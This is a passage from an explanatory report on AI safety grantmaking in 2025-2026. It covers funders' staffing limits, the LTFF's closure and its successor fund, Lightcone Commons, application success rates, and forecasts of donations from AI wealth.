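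One of the funder's critics, who commented on Mendel's post, had sent the funder a list of about ten people he thought would make good grantmakers. Many didn't want to give up their current work but would have helped distribute part of a larger fund while continuing that work. Berger was open to giving money through others where there was a distinctive case for it, but doubted that moving grantmakers from his payroll to a grantee's would save much.

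### Less checking instead of more staff

A commenter named Buhl asked whether Coefficient Giving could investigate grants less. Buhl, an outsider, had the impression that its grantmakers spent a lot of time forming their own detailed views on each grant.

If each investigation took a third less time, the three investigators in the earlier model could handle $45 million of grants a year instead of $30 million, the same increase as hiring one and a half more investigators. But they would make more bad grants, and there might be fewer cases like Theorem, where the extra conversations changed the project.

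Hazell replied in late June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier. Berger had also described shorter investigations and approvals for lower-risk grants. So funders were partly following Buhl's advice while continuing to hire.

### Does active grantmaking work?

Aaron Scher wrote in July that grantmakers always seem to think they need more capacity, and asked what would show that they did. He thought the field had plenty of money and too few strong applicants. He argued that existing staff could lower the bar a little and spend more if there were strong applicants, and that extra evaluators would otherwise have little to evaluate. New hires would therefore be valuable mainly if active grantmaking worked. Scher expected active grantmaking to be very hard and hadn't seen evidence to justify confidence in it.

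Muehlhauser had written that his team had seen "strong success" with creating new grantees, but he didn't list the organizations or the failures, or say how long the work had taken. Hazell said that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe. That may well be true, but outsiders still have little evidence for judging these claims.

The public examples only partly fit the model of inventing an organization and then looking for a founder. Theorem's founders came to Mendel with a request, and he enlarged it. Berger's letter gives MATS as an example of a successful early bet. MATS received $250,000 in 2019 as a side project, had five fellows in its first cohort, and now trains around 100 at a time. But people connected to a Stanford student initiative had come up with the idea, so MATS is better evidence for making small grants to unproven teams.

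Scher's account may also be too stark. Hazell remembered plausible proposals waiting in a queue, so new staff could spend at least some of their time on ordinary evaluation. But Muehlhauser intended them to spend most of it on active grantmaking, for which he had published the least evidence.

### After the May round

Coefficient Giving's monthly updates from the following summer and autumn show that it was still recruiting, but don't give the number of grantmakers it hired in the round. In July its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, would take over US AI policy from Muehlhauser and build a new team of grantmakers. By August the organization was also advertising for recruiters, including specialists in headhunting. That fits Muehlhauser's account of how hard the jobs are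 to fill, though an organization with a rapidly growing budget would need recruiters in any case.

In May, the money he expected was less certain than his post suggested. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of donations depended on two AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic had listed by late November, when Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen suspected that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth was also tied to AI, so a crash could shrink existing sources of funding as well as new ones. Funders that hire grantmakers early could end up with more than they need, but if they wait for the donations before training anyone, they will be short of staff when the money arrives.

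## 2026: whether a new organization can get funded

Founders of AI safety organizations had more places to ask for money at the end of 2026 than at the beginning, even though Coefficient Giving stopped taking proposals on AI governance in January and the LTFF closed in August. The newer sources differ a lot in grant size and in who chooses the project.

### Coefficient Giving's search for founders

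Muehlhauser announced a change of approach on 1 December 2025, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025). He wrote that Coefficient Giving had funded dozens of AI safety projects in ten years, but that perhaps most of the activities that would help still had no significant project working on them. His examples included policy work in neglected countries, better systems for reporting AI incidents, and technology for verifying international AI treaties. He blamed these gaps mainly on a lack of promising applications.

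He planned to fill more of these gaps through active grantmaking. The founders his staff recruited could reshape a project to fit their own strengths and views. He wanted to hire several recruiters just to search for founders, and offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate.

On 25 January 2026 Coefficient Giving closed its call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff for this work. According to its *Request for Proposals*, the first form took about an hour and most applicants could expect an answer within a week. But the call had never suited most new organizations. Those with several lines of work were usually out of scope, although staff would consider a new organization built around one well-defined project. First grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year, and the funder preferred that smaller projects apply elsewhere.

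The change helps experienced people who might start an organization but have no plan yet, as long as a recruiter hears of them. It also helps anyone whose idea is already on the funder's list. It excluded outsiders with a narrow, well-developed policy project that nobody at Coefficient Giving had thought of.

That person had another chance from 9 September, when the funder launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of organizations that target catastrophic risks. According to its listing on Manifund, a platform for funding small projects, the call offers $200,000 to $2 million at the earliest stage and more than $200 million to organizations ready to grow very large. It has no deadline, but staff may stop taking submissions if they receive too many. In 2023 Cotra held new organizations to a higher bar than individuals, so a public call for founders is a big change, though the large sums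 don't mean the bar has fallen.

Founders also compete with existing grantees for grantmakers' time. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work was especially proud of cases where grantmakers had encouraged grantees to propose bigger plans. Funding such an expansion takes less staff time per dollar than funding a new organization, so a busy team has a reason to fund expansions first.

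### Small first grants that grew

Some organizations that now receive large grants started with funding near or below Tailwind's $200,000 minimum. MATS, which began with $250,000, hoped to take 120 fellows in each of its summer and winter 2026 programs, according to Ryan Kidd, writing on its behalf. He added that 10% of people who completed the program before 2025 had founded AI safety organizations or teams. A small grant to a training program therefore helped produce other founders, although some of those teams may be inside existing organizations.

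Timaeus, a research group, started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people who chose grants through Manifund. One of them, Abramovitch, later questioned whether grantmakers were scarce. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists another $276,000 for Timaeus, of which $206,000 depended on matching donations. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant.

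The $160 million went to a merged organization, so only part of the growth can be credited to the group that got the first $143,000. Manifund also chose the example for a fundraising appeal. In Coefficient Giving's annual letter, Berger wrote that the early grants that turned out well, including the one to MATS, hadn't always looked especially promising. If so, a grantmaker who funds only obviously promising projects will miss some of the best ones. But to know how often small grants succeed, we'd also need to count the ones that failed.

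The LTFF made more such grants than most funders. Since 2017 it had made over 820, worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $42,000 each.

### Why the LTFF closed

The LTFF still had about $3.7 million when it announced its closure, although in 2023 it had feared it might run out of money. Parikh, who led the fund, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that it was closing because other funders now made many of the kinds of grants that few had made when it began, and because he and the other managers had other work that felt more valuable to them. Habryka, for instance, had just started a new funding platform.

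Parikh also disagreed with the usual view that "evaluator hours" were the largest bottleneck to giving away billions of dollars well. He cared more about whether people in the field could notice important things that others underrated, and then act on them. He thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop this judgement, because grantmakers spend little time building organizations or doing technical work. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who mostly did the kind of work they funded and made grants on the side.

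The LTFF also faced legal difficulties because it was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity. Many of the grants Parikh was most excited about were awkward for a charity to make because they went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for CEA, and he found himself limiting what he would consider.

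If Parikh is right about judgement, Coefficient Giving can hire many full-time grantmakers and still overlook the best unusual projects. But his argument is about giving away billions of dollars, and he agreed that dedicated staff are a great help with the small grants the LTFF specialized in. The fund's part-time managers had left some applicants waiting for months. Evaluators' time could easily be a minor limit on a $20 million grant but the main limit for a founder who needs $50,000. The legal friction was also partly a problem of evaluators' time, because legally awkward grants took more of it.

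### The Transformative AI Fund

The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects, and gave the remaining $0.9 million or so to the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds appointed Lowe Lundin to run the new fund full-time and was hiring a second full-time grantmaker. Anyone can apply at any time without an introduction. Grants are typically below $150,000, and EA Funds expects few above $300,000, so the fund serves founders who need less than Tailwind offers.

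The new fund's weakness is its small budget. It started with about $1 million, enough for six grants of $150,000 or 40 of $25,000. Its two grantmakers have about $500,000 each to give, a small fraction of the amount per employee at Coefficient Giving. The fund said it could use several times its starting budget. It promised a first report with performance figures by the end of the year, and asked people to judge it by its reports rather than its launch announcement.

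Other small grants were available from grantmaking.ai, a new site that lists projects for donors. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, it announced a $1 million round, with grants between $5,000 and $50,000.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's platform, *Lightcone Commons*, uses SFF's S-Process. Funders decide which evaluators to follow, and those who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $10 million, another has $5 million, and both want a project to receive $90,000. The first pays $60,000 and the second $30,000. If the second funder wanted the project to receive $150,000, it would also pay the remaining $60,000.

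Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Moskovitz had offered about $5 million. Individuals, companies and nonprofits can apply by answering four questions. The platform also imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so some founders didn't have to apply again.

Evaluators normally earn 2% of the money they direct. Someone who directs $3 million earns $60,000, for at least 60 to 80 hours' work in their first round. This pays for the judgement of people who don't want to become full-time grantmakers, and fits Parikh's view that good evaluators mostly do other work. (He signed up as one.) But it gives evaluators a reason to compete for funders' trust, and pays them nothing for advising a funder to hold money back.

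The older version of the process had more applications than its evaluators had time to assess properly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has evaluated for it four times, described the latest round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026). The evaluators had over 200 applications even after a first filter, and were supposed to spend 30 hours on them, or about nine minutes each. He always spent more, sometimes several times more, and still felt "starved for time". He would also have been happy to give away far more money than the round had, so SFF appears to have been short of both money and evaluators' time.

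Lightcone Commons staff read every application and give initial ratings. Evaluators don't have to review them all, so they can concentrate on subjects they know. A founder in a popular field may get a more careful reading as a result, but one in an obscure field may get no evaluator.

It could also be slow. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, with recommendations due around 23 October, so someone who applied on 24 August would wait until about 23 January. One reader called this slower than other major grantmakers. Habryka replied that the wait would average about two months after the first round, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in 2027. Some people can also make grants immediately from budgets that funders give them, but there was little of this money in the first round. Lightcone doesn't appear to have published the round's results by early December, so it is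 unclear how much went to new organizations.

A founder who applies to both SFF and Lightcone Commons may not get two separate chances. Tallinn is a major funder of both, and Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, who evaluated for SFF in 2025, also evaluate for the new platform.

### How many applicants succeed

No one seems to have published a success rate for new AI safety organizations seeking funding. Three open calls give a rough idea of the competition, but they covered different kinds of work.

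| Call | Applications | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project, first round | more than 800 | 60 | under 7.5% |
| ACX Grants 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |
| Coefficient Giving's careers call, 2026 | 474 | 28, and up to 16 more | 5.9% to 9.3% |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) funds research through the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so a shortlisted proposal had about a 60% chance of funding. Many of the winners work at universities, and their situation is very different from that of a founder who needs to hire staff and rent an office.

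ACX Grants, run by Scott Alexander, covers all causes. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), he told the 612 unsuccessful applicants that many of them had great ideas. He rejected some of these because he couldn't evaluate them deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them, and others because of conflicts of interest or a lack of money. This is direct evidence that some good projects go unfunded because grantmakers' ability to evaluate them is limited, though he didn't say how many.

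The careers call was for organizations that help people into high-impact careers, including careers outside AI safety. Coefficient Giving had expected to give about $5 million but awarded about $13 million, citing the number and quality of the applications. SFF also exceeded its estimate for its 2025 round, recommending $34.33 million when it had expected $10 million to $20 million. Both funders found more money after seeing the proposals, so founders can't assume that an advertised budget is a fixed limit.

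### The Catalyze cohort

Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit that helps people start AI safety organizations, ran a program in London in the winter of 2024 to 2025. Eleven organizations took part. Catalyze Impact published what they were looking for, and said that a number of them had already received initial funding from its network of donors. Eight of the requests were:

| Organization | Amount sought | Named early support |
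|---|---|---|
| TamperSec | up to $2 million | SFF, Entrepreneur First and others |
| More Light | about $700,000 | |
| Luthien | $500,000 | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund |
| Live Theory | $100,000 to $500,000 | SFF (later in 2025) |
| Wiser Human | $400,000 | |
| A company in stealth mode | $400,000 | |
| Anchor Research | $50,000 to $200,000 | |
| Lyra Research | $100,000 | |

A blank means only that Catalyze named no funder for that organization. Luthien's grant covered part of what it needed. Live Theory is the only one of the 11 on SFF's 2025 list, with $128,000. That is more than the minimum it had asked for, but $70,000 of it depended on matching donations. Catalyze itself received $74,000 in the same round.

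At most, the eight requests total $4.8 million, less than a sixth of what Muehlhauser expected one new grantmaker to direct in a year. A funder short of staff therefore has little reason to spend a grantmaker's time on eight unfamiliar teams.

At least three of the 11 were companies, so they could also look for investors. Netholabs was seeking investment for its next round and was open to nonprofit grants for particular projects. Attracting investors is harder for a group like More Light, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies and has no obvious product to sell.

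### Are organizations scarcer than money?

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, arguing that organizations are now scarcer than money. It said the field has many training courses and fellowships but few ways to help people start an organization. Good founders are hard to find, but more people would try to start organizations if they didn't have to choose between a safe job and months of uncertain fundraising. An early grant makes that choice easier. EA Funds also wanted ideas that no funder would have thought to request. Coefficient Giving's founder search is less likely to find these.

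*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* supports part of this, arguing that many of the people now joining large groups such as METR and Redwood could found organizations that train and recruit others, and would do more good that way. If so, some of the people who could fill the shortage of founders already work in the field, and each new organization would take a capable employee from an existing one.

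The claim about money rests on a forecast. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), Nan Ransohoff estimated that AI wealth could soon add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving. She began with three pools of money:

- The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of a company worth $850 billion is about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's founders own roughly 13% of a company worth $900 billion and have pledged 80% of their wealth, or about $90 billion.
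- Anthropic's employees may have about $60 billion set aside for charity.

The total is $370 billion, and 10% of it is $37 billion a year. If the companies double in value and donors spend 15% a year, the figure is about $111 billion, which she rounded down to $100 billion. She stressed that this is what donors would like to spend, and that actual giving could be much lower.

The 10% rate is the weakest step. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one contributor said that in earlier waves of new wealth, even the rich tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. At those rates, $370 billion would produce $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year. That is probably too low, because well over half of the $370 billion already belongs to a foundation, and by Ransohoff's figures foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year. The contributor also thought her estimate might be far too low. These totals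 cover giving to all causes. The summer funder digest put the OpenAI Foundation's expected spending on AI safety in 2026 at about $250 million, roughly 1% of the $22 billion a year that Ransohoff's method implies for the foundation.

Other critics think there are already plenty of organizations. Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz pointed out in *AI's new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy* (Fortune, 2026) that MacKenzie Scott had given more than $26 billion to existing nonprofits since 2019, and that most recipients reported stronger finances and larger programs. A post in the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* argued that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively. Both are good arguments that charity in general has room for the money, but they have little bearing on AI safety, which has far fewer established groups than job training or global health.

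*How to Actually Spend Billions on AI Safety*, a May 2026 essay from The Counterfactual, accepts that AI safety research can't absorb billions, because only a few thousand people work in the field. But it argues that media and political campaigns could, since film studios, advertisers and lobbyists already know how to spend such sums. US charities can't pay for election campaigns, which rules out part of this plan for many donors. The essay's own example, a well-reviewed documentary about AI, earned only $713,480 in US cinemas. Somebody would still have to choose the campaigns and find people to run them. The essay calls the lack of grantmakers "a binding constraint on everything else", but its evidence for this comes from Coefficient Giving's grantmakers.
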